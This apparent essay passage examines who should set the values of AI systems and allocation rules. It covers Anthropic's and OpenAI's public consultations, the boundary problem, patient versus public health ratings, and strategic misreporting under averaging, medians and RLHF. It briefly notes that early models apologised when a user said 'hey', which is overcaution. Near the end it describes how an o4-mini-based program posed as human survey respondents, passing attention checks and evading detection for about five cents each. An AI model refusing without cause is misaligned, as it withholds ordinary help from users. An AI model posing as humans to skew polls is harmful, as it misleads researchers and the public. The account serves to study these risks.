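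The clearest difference was in social bias. One test checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question gives too little information to answer it. The public model showed less bias in all nine categories, with the biggest improvements on disability and physical appearance. Anthropic described the overall difference as clear but small.

On a set of opinion poll questions, the model trained on the public's principles matched every political group's answers slightly less closely than the other model did, by 2 to 3 percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the model more often declined to give an opinion, in keeping with the principles on impartiality. If so, it was doing something the public had asked for, and matching people's opinions is a poor test of whether a model follows their wishes.

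None of these tests directly measured whether either model followed its constitution. Anthropic also found that choices made outside the constitution mattered a great deal. Early versions of both models could respond to "hey" by apologising for their previous harmful responses, because the training put too much weight on harmlessness. The developers reduced that weight, which participants had not voted on, until the models behaved sensibly.

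Anthropic could have refused any of the public's principles. The models were an experiment, and the company kept writing its products' constitution itself. But in 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, about being understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

### OpenAI's collective alignment study

OpenAI's counterpart to the constitution is the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave. In *Collective alignment* (2025), the company compared the Spec with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. All of them could read English, and roughly a third lived in the United States. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, and explained the rankings, but did not review the Spec itself. For each prompt, OpenAI had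 generated three answers to reflect different opinions, and the fourth came from its GPT-4o model.

OpenAI then had a newer model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Spec. Its rankings agreed with participants' about 80% of the time. If that figure is the share of answer pairs ranked in the same order, a random ranking would have scored 50%. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

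The 80% is weaker evidence of public support for the Spec than it looks. OpenAI points out that GPT-5 Thinking had already learned from data on human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the Spec. It might have matched people's rankings fairly well without the Spec. Having it rank the answers again with no Spec, or with a deliberately different one, would help separate the Spec's effect from that of the earlier training.

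OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals by two methods. In the automated method, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the rankings and explanations, drafted changes to the Spec, and tested which drafts made the ranking model's choices match participants' more often. In the second method, a researcher read people's responses as a whole and drafted the changes, and a model then checked whether participants' explanations supported, contradicted or did not address each one. For one conversation, the researcher inferred that people would want the chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. The automated method can process explanations from a million people, far more than a researcher can read. However, a change that raises agreement may only suit the way one model interprets the Spec, and OpenAI accepts that another model could produce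 different results.

OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, postponing others and setting others aside. According to the website LLMBase, one change clarified that the models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. OpenAI refused to allow more political content tailored to particular recipients, despite substantial support for it among participants. It also held off on allowing erotica for adults.

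OpenAI's reasons deserve some weight. Its reviewers considered whether a permissive rule could enable mass manipulation, and someone who sees one persuasive message cannot easily judge the effect of ten million different ones. OpenAI also notes that participants judged erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance. The reviewers had information that participants lacked, but they worked for a company with a commercial interest in the outcome, and no participant could overrule or appeal their decision.

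The public also had the least influence over the rules that users and developers cannot override. OpenAI said it was less likely to adopt a change the higher the affected rule stood in the Spec's hierarchy. So people had the best chance of changing defaults, many of which they could already override themselves.

OpenAI is fairly open about other limits. Its choice of prompts shaped the feedback. It focused on preferences that participants shared, leaving disagreements for later research. It also worried that the process might not confer enough legitimacy because it had so many automated parts, which people find hard to interpret. Perhaps most seriously, it never showed participants the final proposals, so they could not point out any misunderstandings. The Pittsburgh food project had at least let each participant choose the scoring rule that would represent them.

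### Who writes the rules now?

OpenAI does not seem to have published a second round of the study. Before that study, it had made some changes to an earlier version of the Spec based on pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and in 2023 it had funded ten teams to test ways of gathering public input. The political theorist Hélène Landemore, who advised the 2023 programme, argues in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026) that the programme achieved far less than the company's reach would have allowed.

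In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI explains that anyone at the company can propose changes to the spec and that people from several departments approve the final text. Public feedback can prompt revisions, as can problems the company finds itself, changes in its safety policy, and new products.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it did so because models increasingly need good judgment in situations their instructions do not cover. The company still writes the Spec and sets the boundaries within which developers and users direct the models, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This gives users a good deal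 of control over what a model does for them, but much less over how it treats everyone else.

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of short principles with *Claude's Constitution*. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) generally prefer cultivating good values and judgment to imposing strict rules, and they explain their reasoning at length. They credit Anthropic colleagues, outside reviewers and several Claude models. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the company consulted experts in law, philosophy, theology and psychology. Landemore objects that Anthropic asked its own model for input but not the tens of millions of people who talk to it.

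Anthropic has also asked its users how they use AI, what they hope for from it and what they fear. Nearly 81,000 people took part in the study, which Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page describes as the largest qualitative study of its kind. Many wanted more time for life outside work, according to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report*. These answers could influence what Anthropic builds, but a wish for more free time does not settle how a model should treat people with competing claims.

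The new kind of constitution would also be harder to put to a vote. Someone can decide in a few seconds whether they agree that an AI should not say racist things. It takes much longer to decide whether several pages of argument strike the right balance between human oversight and ethics, and people would probably want to discuss the question first.

### Proposals that would give the public more power

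The Democracy Levels framework, which Aviv Ovadya and colleagues proposed in 2024, grades organisations by how much decision-making power they hand to a democratic process. At the lowest level, an organisation decides alone. The grade rises as public processes go from informing its decisions to making binding ones to setting their own agenda. Anthropic's and OpenAI's exercises informed decisions without binding anyone, so they belong near the bottom. The framework helps expose inflated claims about "democratic" AI, but a process could earn a high grade and still choose an unfair criterion.

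Landemore's August essay proposes a worldwide consultation in three stages. AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask as many people as possible what AI should and should never do, and produce a draft within months. People from different countries would then discuss the draft online, with AI systems as facilitators. Finally, local and national assemblies, combined with referendums where possible, would feed into a global citizens' assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier versions.

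Landemore concedes that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, partly because the models that summarise people's answers could distort them. *The Economist* compared 25 models' answers with World Values Survey results from 88 countries and found that the models' answers were often more extreme than the average respondent's. Landemore would break the results down by region instead of averaging them and use the later stages to check the models' work.

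In September, Landemore and Audrey Tang (2026) called for a global citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*. Tang is Taiwan's cyber ambassador and was its first digital minister. They argue that companies and governments would all prefer to slow AI development together, but each will race ahead if it expects the others to. Slowing down together requires a way to verify that rivals are keeping to the agreement and a witness that everyone trusts. Evaluators who are hired by a company and apply that company's own risk thresholds cannot provide that assurance.

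The same objection applies to consultations about how a model should behave, since the organisers of Anthropic's and OpenAI's exercises chose the participants, the method and how to turn answers into rules. An independent assembly could at least make those choices without answering to the company. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) included an independent transnational assembly, chosen by lot, among five designs for involving the public in AI governance.

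There is little evidence yet on how such an assembly would perform. Landemore cites Anthropic's experiment as evidence that public input can make a model better, but the evidence is mainly a small difference on one bias test. Meta's forums are better evidence that large-scale discussion is practical. In 2022 the company brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in small online groups to discuss harassment in virtual reality, and it later held two forums on generative AI with more than 1,000 people each. However, a company can hold such discussions without acting on them.

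Landemore also points to national assemblies in Ireland and France, whose results depended heavily on who had the power to reject their proposals. Ireland's assembly on abortion led to a referendum in 2018, in which voters removed the constitutional ban. In France, President Macron promised to put forward the climate convention's proposals "without filter", but the government weakened or dropped many of them. A global assembly on AI would have no electorate or parliament behind it. Landemore compares the authority of its conclusions to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce, though governments that ignore it suffer some damage to their reputation. She accepts that many of its signatories violate it every day.

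## Whose judgments should count?

Anthropic asked American adults for principles, OpenAI asked English readers in 19 countries, and Landemore would like to ask the world. None of these groups could have chosen its own members. If a city's residents vote on whether commuters should have a say in how its AI system allocates treatment, someone must already have decided that commuters can't take part in that vote. An earlier vote on whether to include them would raise the same problem. Political theorists call this the boundary problem, and Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, describes it as an infinite regress. In practice, the people who already have a vote decide. American women first got the vote when men voted to give it to them, as Baum (2020) points out in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*.

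Baum argues that designing any system that follows society's views takes three decisions: whose views count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). A designer has to make all three before the system can learn anything, and so cannot leave them to the AI. The results can vary enormously. In 41 studies of how people weigh the future against the present, the measured discount rates ran from −6%, which makes later gains worth more than immediate ones, to infinity, which makes later gains worth nothing. Baum thinks such decisions can matter more than whether a system learns its ethics from people, because a designer who starts from ethical theory must also decide whose welfare counts.

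### Everyone affected

Under the all-affected principle, everyone a decision affects should have a say in it, but it can be hard to determine who is affected. Suppose a health service can fund either hip replacements or a cancer drug. If only people whose situation changes count as affected, then only the patients whose treatment is funded would have the right to decide, and nobody could tell who was entitled to vote until after the decision. Both groups have something at stake, so it seems better to include everyone whom any of the options could affect. But the health service could also have spent the money on dentistry, and the government could have spent it on schools or foreign aid, so many more people could count as affected.

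Goodin, in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, concludes from this reasoning that, ideally, almost everybody on Earth would have a vote on almost every decision, wherever it was made. Goodin accepts that this is impractical and suggests looking for arrangements that come close to it. Lagerspetz replies that people wanted the principle in order to draw boundaries, and that a principle that allows no boundaries in the ideal case cannot be used to decide which ones to draw in practice. *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos* (2012) instead defends the narrower reading, on which only the people actually affected count.

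Including too many people also causes problems. Lagerspetz imagines a decision that affects 1,000 people but on which another million may vote. Goodin thinks this is harmless, because people with nothing at stake would vote at random and their votes would cancel out. But a million random votes rarely cancel exactly. The gap between the two sides has a standard deviation of 1,000 votes, so the 1,000 affected people would lose about 16% of the time even if they all wanted the same thing. Lagerspetz also points out that real voters often follow prejudices or trivial interests instead of voting at random. If the million leaned against the affected group by only 50.1% to 49.9%, the group would usually lose.

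Surveys make this worse, because respondents with no stake in a question usually answer it anyway. In a representative sample of 2,000 adults, about two people would have a condition that affects one person in a thousand.

### Residents, users and humanity

A narrower principle gives a say to everyone who is subject to an authority. Lagerspetz links it to historical arguments for extending the vote, such as Olympe de Gouges's argument during the French Revolution that if the law could send women to the scaffold, women should be able to sit in the legislature. A city's residents have a strong claim to a say in how an AI system allocates the city's services. They cannot easily opt out, and they can already object through courts and elections. The principle gives less guidance about a chatbot whose maker applies one set of rules in many countries, and the Moral Machine's country clusters suggest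 that national publics would write different rules. The principle also leaves out foreigners affected by a decision.

Companies can most easily ask their users, who know the product and have chosen it. But users' interests can conflict with other people's, as in Baum's example of a self-driving car. Occupants gain from a fast journey, while almost everyone else gains from lower energy use. A study that Baum cites found that programming alone could change a car's energy efficiency by 13%. A car that learns from its occupants gives no weight to the people who breathe the air outside. In a hospital, it is unclear who the users are, because staff operate the allocation system but patients' lives depend on its results.

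Asking all of humanity avoids favouring a company's customers or one country's citizens. Baum quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued for this approach in 2004 partly because he thought programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else. But most allocation decisions are local, and Lagerspetz observes that even the most ardent cosmopolitans would not want a world government to settle every issue. Including everyone also means including people with murderous preferences. A designer could exclude them but would have to define who they are, and ideas about madness have changed greatly over the centuries.

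### People who live with a condition

People who have a condition know things about it that others have to imagine. Health economists have studied how much this matters because they compare treatments using ratings of conditions, on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health). In one common method, the time trade-off, people say how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with the condition. Someone who answers seven rates the condition at 0.7.

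Suppose a health service can fund either a treatment that gives patients ten years in a disabled state or one that gives them six years in full health. If the public values the disabled state at 0.4, the first treatment is worth 10 × 0.4 = 4 years of full health, so the second ranks higher. If people who live in that state value it at 0.7, the first treatment is worth 7 years and ranks higher. The ranking switches at 0.6, so the choice of respondents determines which treatment ranks higher whenever the two groups' ratings fall on opposite sides of 0.6.

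Average differences in real studies are much smaller than 0.3. Peeters (2011), in *Mind the gap*, pooled 30 studies in which both patients and other people gave ratings. On average, patients' ratings were higher by 0.05 with the time trade-off and by 0.04 when people marked a point on a visual scale. There was no significant difference when people chose between living with a condition and taking a gamble. Dolders, Zeegers and colleagues (2006) had earlier found no significant difference at all in *A meta-analysis demonstrates no significant differences between patient and population preferences*.

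These averages combine two kinds of study. *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* distinguishes whose values to use from whether people should rate their own state or an imagined one. In 22 of Peeters's 25 time trade-off comparisons, both groups rated a written description, and patients' ratings were only 0.02 higher. In the other three, patients rated their own health, and the difference was 0.24. A gap of 0.05 would change the ranking of the two treatments only if the public's rating fell between 0.55 and 0.6, but a gap of 0.24 would change it for any public rating between 0.36 and 0.6.

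Three comparisons are too few to establish the size of the gap, but a much larger study also suggests that experience matters. *An experience- and preference-based EQ-5D-3L value set* used ratings from 4,683 patients with fractures, and those ratings agreed poorly with every set of values based on imagined health states.

There are several possible explanations for why patients rate their condition higher than healthy people do. According to *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years*, patients adapt physically and emotionally, while healthy people focus on what the condition takes away and overlook what it leaves unchanged. *A Generalized Measurement Model to Quantify Health* suggests that healthy people may also lack the information or imagination to judge severe conditions. *Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer Utility Values* adds that patients may interpret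 the descriptions or use the scale differently, in which case a higher rating does not necessarily mean a better life.

Prejudice is another possible explanation for the gap, and federal officials suspected it in Oregon. But if dislike of particular illnesses were the main cause, one might expect the gap to widen when researchers name the illness. In Peeters's data, the gap was narrower in the studies that named the illness, although only three studies did not.

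Whom we should ask depends on why patients and healthy people rate life with a disability differently. If healthy people forget that a wheelchair user still has friends and a job, they are making a mistake, so patients' ratings are better evidence. Patients' adaptation is harder to assess, because someone who has found new pleasures and someone who has stopped hoping for much might give the same rating.

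Health agencies disagree about whose values to use. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence and the Dutch Health Care Institute have favoured the general public's values, while Sweden's agency for dental and pharmaceutical benefits prefers patients' values, according to *Do socio-demographic characteristics and/or health status explain the magnitude of differences*. Garratt, Stavem and colleagues (2024) interviewed a representative sample of adults for Norway's new set of values, as described in *EQ-5D-5L value set for Norway*. *Estimating a social value set for EQ-5D-5L in Sweden* reports the main argument on each side. EuroQol, the group behind a widely used health questionnaire, supports asking the public because taxpayers fund health services. The Swedish agency holds that people with a condition know it best. Researchers are also divided. *Whom should we ask?* identified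 82 articles with arguments for one side or the other and sorted the arguments into 16 themes favouring patients and 19 favouring the public.

I think both arguments are sound, but they support different kinds of authority.

People with chronic pain know what living with it is like in a way that other taxpayers don't, but this gives them no special right to decide how much of the budget should go to pain. Everyone who pays taxes has a claim to help decide that. A health service could therefore take its ratings of each condition from people who have it, and ask the public how to weigh one patient's gain against another's.

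### Doctors, developers and the public

Experts also know things the public does not, and they often judge fairness differently. In *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources*, Krütli, Rosemann and colleagues (2016) asked 1,267 people in Switzerland to rate principles for allocating donor kidneys, hospital beds in an epidemic, and joint replacements. For kidneys, 84% of lay people thought it fair to treat the sickest first, and 70% to follow the waiting list. The most popular principle among general practitioners was to favour patients likely to survive longest, which 80% called fair.

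The doctors may have noticed problems that lay people missed. Some ethicists reject waiting lists because such lists favour well-off people and invite corruption. Doctors' answers also varied with the resource being allocated, while lay people's hardly did. Self-interest does not seem to explain the doctors' views, since only 44% of them thought it fair to give essential workers such as hospital staff priority for beds. But medical students gave similar answers, so long experience with patients cannot be the whole explanation. And being able to predict how long a patient will live gives a doctor no special knowledge of how much survival should count.

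Replacing developers' judgments with the public's could make an AI system give less weight to fairness, which some supporters of public input may not expect. Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022), in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, surveyed a sample of Americans matched to the census, crowdworkers who do small paid tasks online, and people who work on AI. Participants picked the five most important of twelve values for AI systems. Of the census-matched group, 76% picked safety, and over 60% picked performance, privacy and accountability. AI practitioners chose safety and performance less often and fairness, dignity and inclusiveness more often. When fairness conflicted with performance, the public was almost equally divided, while practitioners were more likely to put fairness first.

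Most of the practitioners had answered a call on Twitter, so they may not be typical. About 52% of them leaned liberal, compared with 26% of the public sample, and Jakesch and colleagues estimate that this political gap accounts for about 27% of the two groups' difference over fairness. Crowdworkers had priorities close to the public's but were less likely to put performance ahead of fairness.

Members of a single public also disagree widely. Reckers-Droog, van Exel and Brouwer (2018), in *Who should receive treatment?*, matched 261 Dutch adults to three views about health care. About 65% thought everyone had an equal right to care, whatever it cost. Another 22.5% wanted limits, particularly on treatment that prolongs life without making it worth living, and 7% wanted to get as much health as possible from the budget. The rest did not fit any of these views.

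The researchers then asked whether an extra year of life should go to a group of children or a group of people over 70. Among participants who chose a group, 94% chose the children. But more than half declined to choose, so only about 44% of the whole sample chose the children. Over 80% of those who declined held the equal-rights view. An analyst who discarded their answers to fit a formula would leave out many of the people who object to ranking patients at all.

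### When the choice matters less

Groups that one might expect to disagree give similar answers on some questions. When Cooper and colleagues offered gambles to British adults, 87% showed an aversion to inequality in society. The correlation between this aversion and participants' position on a left–right scale was −0.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The analysis included about 270 people, which is enough to rule out a strong connection but not a weak one.

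A sample with too many Labour voters would therefore probably have given much the same result as a balanced one. The method of combining answers mattered more. Average life satisfaction in the UK was 7.45 out of 10. Cooper and colleagues calculated the level that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual unequal distribution. This was 6.53 using the mean of participants' valuations and 5.69 using the median.

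Jakesch and colleagues did find a political divide, with liberals more likely to put fairness ahead of performance. The results may differ because Jakesch and colleagues asked Americans about fairness as a general value, while Cooper and colleagues asked Britons to choose between concrete outcomes. Even where political groups agree, a sample with too many contented people could distort the result, because people in Layard and Oparina's survey who were very satisfied with their own lives were much less averse to inequality.

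### People who cannot answer

A social welfare function involves both the people whose judgments determine p and the people whose benefits enter the formula. A baby cannot judge what is fair, but a designer can still count the years of life a ventilator would give the baby. For people who cannot make such judgments, having their benefits counted may matter more than having a say.

Arrhenius, in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, separates the question of how much knowledge and rationality voters need from that of whom proxies could represent. Both questions apply to children, and about a quarter of the world's population is under 15. Baum thinks that leaving children out may not matter greatly if their parents have a say, because parents invest heavily in their children's success. But young people's views differ from their parents' on some subjects, and older children could answer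 many of the questions put to the public themselves.

Nobody can survey people who do not exist yet. Someone could answer for them, but Lagerspetz denies that this would be a form of participation, since unborn people cannot authorise their representatives. Answering for them might still lead to better decisions. But future people could vastly outnumber us. If each had a vote through a proxy, the proxies would decide everything, and whoever chose the proxies would largely determine the result.

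*Future People, the All Affected Principle* examines whether democracy can deal with future generations if it works by adding up interests. It concludes that this model must at some point give way to one that aims to find the right answer. The second model suits fairness judgments fairly well, because respondents are already supposed to judge what other people should get. Researchers would still have to ask them about cases in which a gain today harms people in 2100.

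Animals' behaviour and brain activity provide some evidence of what they want, but a person has to interpret it. Baum warns that farm robots that learn their values only from people could continue the mistreatment of livestock. A designer could include animals' suffering in the formula without assuming that animals have views about inequality. But someone would have to decide how much that suffering counts, and the public is not neutral on this because it likes cheap meat.

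### What reweighting can and cannot fix

Even after a designer has chosen a population, getting a sample that resembles it takes work. For *The Relevance of Personal Characteristics in Allocating Health Care Resources*, a study of health priorities, Winkelhage and Diederich (2012) advertised for participants in local newspapers in Bremen. Few people with little education replied, so they also recruited at places such as helpdesks for unemployed people. This mattered because participants' priorities varied with their education.

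A cheaper remedy is reweighting, which gives more weight to answers from groups that are underrepresented in the sample. Suppose half of a population has a degree, but 80 of 100 respondents do. Each graduate's answer gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each non-graduate's gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. If 30% of the graduates and 60% of the others favour a rule, weighting raises measured support from 36% to 45%. The weighted result depends heavily on the 20 non-graduates, so it is only about as precise as one from an unweighted sample of 64. Reckers-Droog and colleagues weighted their answers by age, gender and education, and by the same calculation their 261 respondents gave about the same precision as an unweighted sample of 214.

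Reweighting assumes that the 20 non-graduates who answered resemble the many who did not. If those 20 are unusually interested in medicine, giving their answers more weight will not correct for that. Reweighting also cannot add people who had no chance to answer, so no set of weights could make OpenAI's sample represent people who do not read English. It cannot fix a misleading question, and a small minority is still small in a perfectly representative sample. Researchers must also choose which population the sample should match. Weighting it to match the adults of Britain does not show that they were the right people to ask.

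### A test for choosing a population

The political philosopher David Miller, whose earlier work defended the use of popular beliefs, offers a more manageable way to approach the boundary problem. Miller, in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, argues that we should consider who decides together with where and to whom the decisions apply and which issues are open for decision. A designer could adapt this into four questions about a particular system:

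1. What exactly will the answers decide? Rating life with a condition and deciding how much priority the worst-off should get may call for different respondents.
2. Why should these people's answers count? If they are evidence, the respondents need to know the subject. If people have a right to decide, the respondents should be those who have to live under the result.
3. Who will bear the effects without being able to answer, and does the formula include their benefits?
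4. Would the system decide differently if another group with a reasonable claim had answered?

Doctors would estimate the ten years and the six that the two treatments provide, people with the disability would rate life with it, and residents covered by the health service would decide how much priority to give patients who are worse off. The designer would then replace the patients' rating of 0.7 with the public's 0.4, which would reverse the ranking of the treatments. More data from either group would not settle which rating to use. The health service should publish both results, explain why it relies on the patients' rating, and give people who disagree a way to challenge it. If both groups had rated life with the disability above 0.6, the service could have funded the first treatment without deciding whose rating was better.

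## Can people game the process?

Suppose the health service announces that it will fund the ten-year treatment if patients' average rating of life with the disability is above 0.6. A patient whose honest rating is 0.7 wants that treatment, so they have a reason to answer 1 instead. That would be a strategic report, an answer given to influence the result rather than to state one's view. People can also do this for unselfish reasons, as when someone who sincerely thinks the worst-off deserve more help exaggerates on their behalf.

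### Averages and medians

Suppose five people are setting an AI system's inequality aversion on a scale from 0 to 1. They prefer 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and each wants the result to be as close as possible to their own figure. If the system uses the average and everyone is honest, the result is 0.50. The person who wants 0.8 can raise it to 0.54 by reporting 1.0. If the scale had no upper limit, they could raise it to 0.8 by reporting 2.3.

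The others can do the same. If the person who wants 0.6 now reports 0.9, the average rises to 0.60. The system in the earlier example switches from (16, 1) to (6, 6) at about 0.55, so it would now choose (6, 6). If the two people who want less aversion then answer 0, the average falls to 0.48, and the person who wants 0.6 can bring it back to 0.50 by answering 1.0. The lies cancel out only because these five views are symmetrical. With views of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, honest answers average 0.46, but the average settles at 0.40 once everyone exaggerates as much as is useful to them. The answers would then show two extreme camps in a group that mostly holds moderate views, and anyone who stayed honest would have lost influence to those who didn't.

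With the median, the last person gains nothing by lying. The middle answer is 0.5 whether they say 0.8 or 1.0, and they can move it only by reporting less than 0.5, which takes it further from what they want. A rule is strategyproof if no one can do better by lying than by being honest, whatever the others say. The median is strategyproof when people choose a single number and prefer results closer to their own ideal.

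This does not guarantee a good result. Rollmann points out in *Voting over Resource Allocation* that the median also allows stable outcomes that are worse for everybody. If all five people reported 0.9, nobody could change the median alone, although all of them would prefer 0.8. People seem unlikely to end up there, since honesty is simpler and safe. Under the average, people do lie in equilibrium, but the outcome is unique and no alternative would be better for everyone.

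### What the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies

The median is unusual in giving voters no reason to lie. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite separately proved that any rule for picking one winner from three or more options either always follows one particular voter or sometimes rewards a voter for lying. The result applies when voters may rank the options in any order and every option can win under some set of votes.

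The theorem does not show that people will lie often, know enough about other people's votes to lie successfully, or do much damage by lying. In a survey of 2,000 people, moving one answer from 0.8 to 1.0 changes the average by 0.0001. The theorem also does not apply to every learned criterion. A researcher who has already decided to fit a power mean needs only one number from the public, p, and people with an ideal value of p will not usually rank the alternatives in an arbitrary order. This also supports Layard and Oparina's preference for the median, though their respondents rated steps on a life-satisfaction scale and did not name a value directly. The exception covers fewer cases when a criterion has several weights, and fewer still when a reward model has to score any text a chatbot might write.

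### When a majority and a minority both exaggerate

Feffer and colleagues also worked out what happens in their model of averaged preference vectors when the two groups report strategically. In the earlier example, where 70% of people care only about urgency and 30% only about survival, the minority wins 25.8% of contested cases if both groups report honestly.

The majority can do better by pretending that good survival prospects should count against a patient. If it reports the vector (0.904, −0.429) instead of (1, 0), it contributes 0.7 × −0.429 = −0.3 to the average weight on survival, which cancels the minority's 0.3 × 1. The average then points in the same direction as the majority's true vector, so the majority wins every contested case. Feffer and colleagues proved that the majority can always do this, whatever the minority reports.

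The minority has much less to gain. If the majority stayed honest, the minority's best lie would be to claim that urgency should count against a patient, which would raise its share from 25.8% to about 28.2%. If the majority also lies, no report gets the minority anything in this example.

A stable outcome, in which neither group could gain by changing its report, exists only if

angle between the groups' true vectors < π − arcsin(α / (1 − α))

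where α is now the minority's share of the population, not inequality aversion. For a minority of 30%, the limit is about 154.6°. For one of 45% it is about 125.1°. Whenever the groups are closer together than this, a stable outcome exists and the majority wins 100% of contested cases in it. When they are further apart, each group can always improve on its last report after seeing the other's, so the result depends on who answers last.

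Feffer and colleagues argue informally that members of a group can produce this outcome without conspiring if they know the group sizes and the direction of the average. They could learn these from a published criterion and an opinion poll. But one voter among a million gains almost nothing from working out the best lie, so an organisation would probably have to do it for voters.

Feffer and colleagues compare averaging with two other rules. One takes the median of each weight separately. No individual can gain by lying under this rule, although a coordinated group sometimes can. In the two-group model, the majority gets exactly the weights it wants, even when everyone is honest. The other rule, random dictatorship, picks one person at random and uses that person's criterion. Nobody has a reason to lie, because their answer matters only if they are picked.

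| Rule | Can one person gain by lying? | Minority's share of contested cases, honest reports | Minority's share, strategic reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the vectors | Yes | 25.8% | 0% |
| Median of each weight | No | 0% | 0% |
| One person chosen at random | No | 30% on average | 30% on average |

Few people would want to live under random dictatorship, even though it looks best in the table. Gibbard thought it left too much to chance. Some draws would select a bigot's criterion. If a hospital drew one person's criterion and kept it, the minority would have a 30% chance of winning every contested case and a 70% chance of winning none. If the hospital drew again for each lung, each group would win roughly in proportion to its size, but decisions would be inconsistent, as they are when groups take turns.

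### Strategic annotators

The same problem arises when developers train language models on people's comparisons. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that annotators become strategic once they understand the rule that combines their answers, and that the Borda count implicit in standard reward models gives them a reason to misreport. In the example of the shared meal, the Borda count protected the vegetarians by picking vegetable curry over beef stew. With 100 diners, 60 of them meat-eaters, stew wins if just 21 meat-eaters falsely rank plain rice above curry, because curry's average then falls below stew's 60%. They risk little by lying, because rice would lose even if all 60 meat-eaters did the same.

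Whoever supplies the options can also affect the result. Halpern and colleagues explain that adding near-copies of an answer can change the scores a reward model learns, even if nobody's opinion changes. On a site like Polis, where participants write the statements, a group could try something similar on purpose. This is one reason to remove duplicates, as the organisers of Anthropic's exercise did.

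*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows how one annotator can gain at another's expense by misreporting their preferences. Suppose the first annotator cares only about how detailed an answer is, and the second only about how cautious it is. Answer A rates 1/2 on both. Answer B rates 3/4 on detail and 0 on caution. If both report honestly, A is worth 1/2 to each annotator, and its total of 1 beats B's 3/4. But if the first annotator pretends to dislike caution as strongly as they like detail, A appears to be worth nothing to the first annotator. Its total falls to 1/2, and B wins. The liar's benefit rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the honest annotator's falls from 1/2 to 0.

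In the worst case, a single strategic annotator can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group by claiming to care intensely about a trait that matters to nobody. Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that MaxMin training is open to manipulation. Because it favours the worst-served group, it gives every group a reason to look badly served.

Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to prove that a method that prevents all such lies, called strategyproof, can guarantee no more than 1/k of the best achievable average benefit, where k is the number of annotators. The guarantee is this low because such a method must either obey one fixed annotator, even when all the others want the opposite, or always choose between the same two answers, even when everyone dislikes both. This is a worst case, and the loss would be smaller in ordinary disagreements.

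Kleine Buening and colleagues' own proposal gives up perfect strategyproofness. It estimates each annotator's weights and takes the median of each weight. To allow for uncertainty, it assumes the least favourable medians consistent with the data and picks the behaviour that does best on that assumption. The limit on what an annotator can gain by lying roughly halves when they make four times as many comparisons. This guarantee assumes that the system can adjust each trait independently of the others, which is doubtful for traits like detail and brevity. They also show that the result approaches the best average benefit as the number of annotators grows, but this can't be true of every population, because if 70% of people hold one view and 30% another, the median stays with the 70% however many annotators a company hires.

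Another approach is to pay for honesty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payment schemes for cases where nobody can check the right answer. One, the Bayesian truth serum, asks people for their own answer and a prediction of everyone else's, and pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) looks for a way to combine feedback that encourages truthful answers when the feedback arrives continuously, as when drivers rate the routes a navigation app suggests. According to the paper, existing methods for weighting such workers largely assume they are honest. Payments may be enough for someone comparing chatbot answers for a wage, but they would have to be enormous to outweigh a patient's interest in getting a lung.

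### Fake respondents

The median's protection has a serious gap because it assumes that each person answers once. Suppose 1,000 people's preferred levels of inequality aversion are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the mean and median are both 0.50. Someone then adds 120 fake respondents who all answer 1. The mean rises to about 0.554 and the median to about 0.56, so the median moves slightly further than the mean, even though it is the strategyproof rule. Either result is high enough to switch the system from (16, 1) to (6, 6).

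Fake survey respondents used to be fairly easy to spot. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, used OpenAI's o4-mini model to build a program that creates ones that are harder to spot. The program gave each respondent an age, income, education and party, stored its earlier answers, and could type with plausible mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. It also declined 97.7% of the time when given tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as reciting the US Constitution.

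One added sentence could also bias the program's answers. It named China as America's main military rival in 86.3% of trials, but in only 11.7% when told never to answer negatively about China. Seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign had about 1,600 respondents on average, and Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 biased respondents could have changed which candidate led in each. Each survey the program completed cost about five cents.

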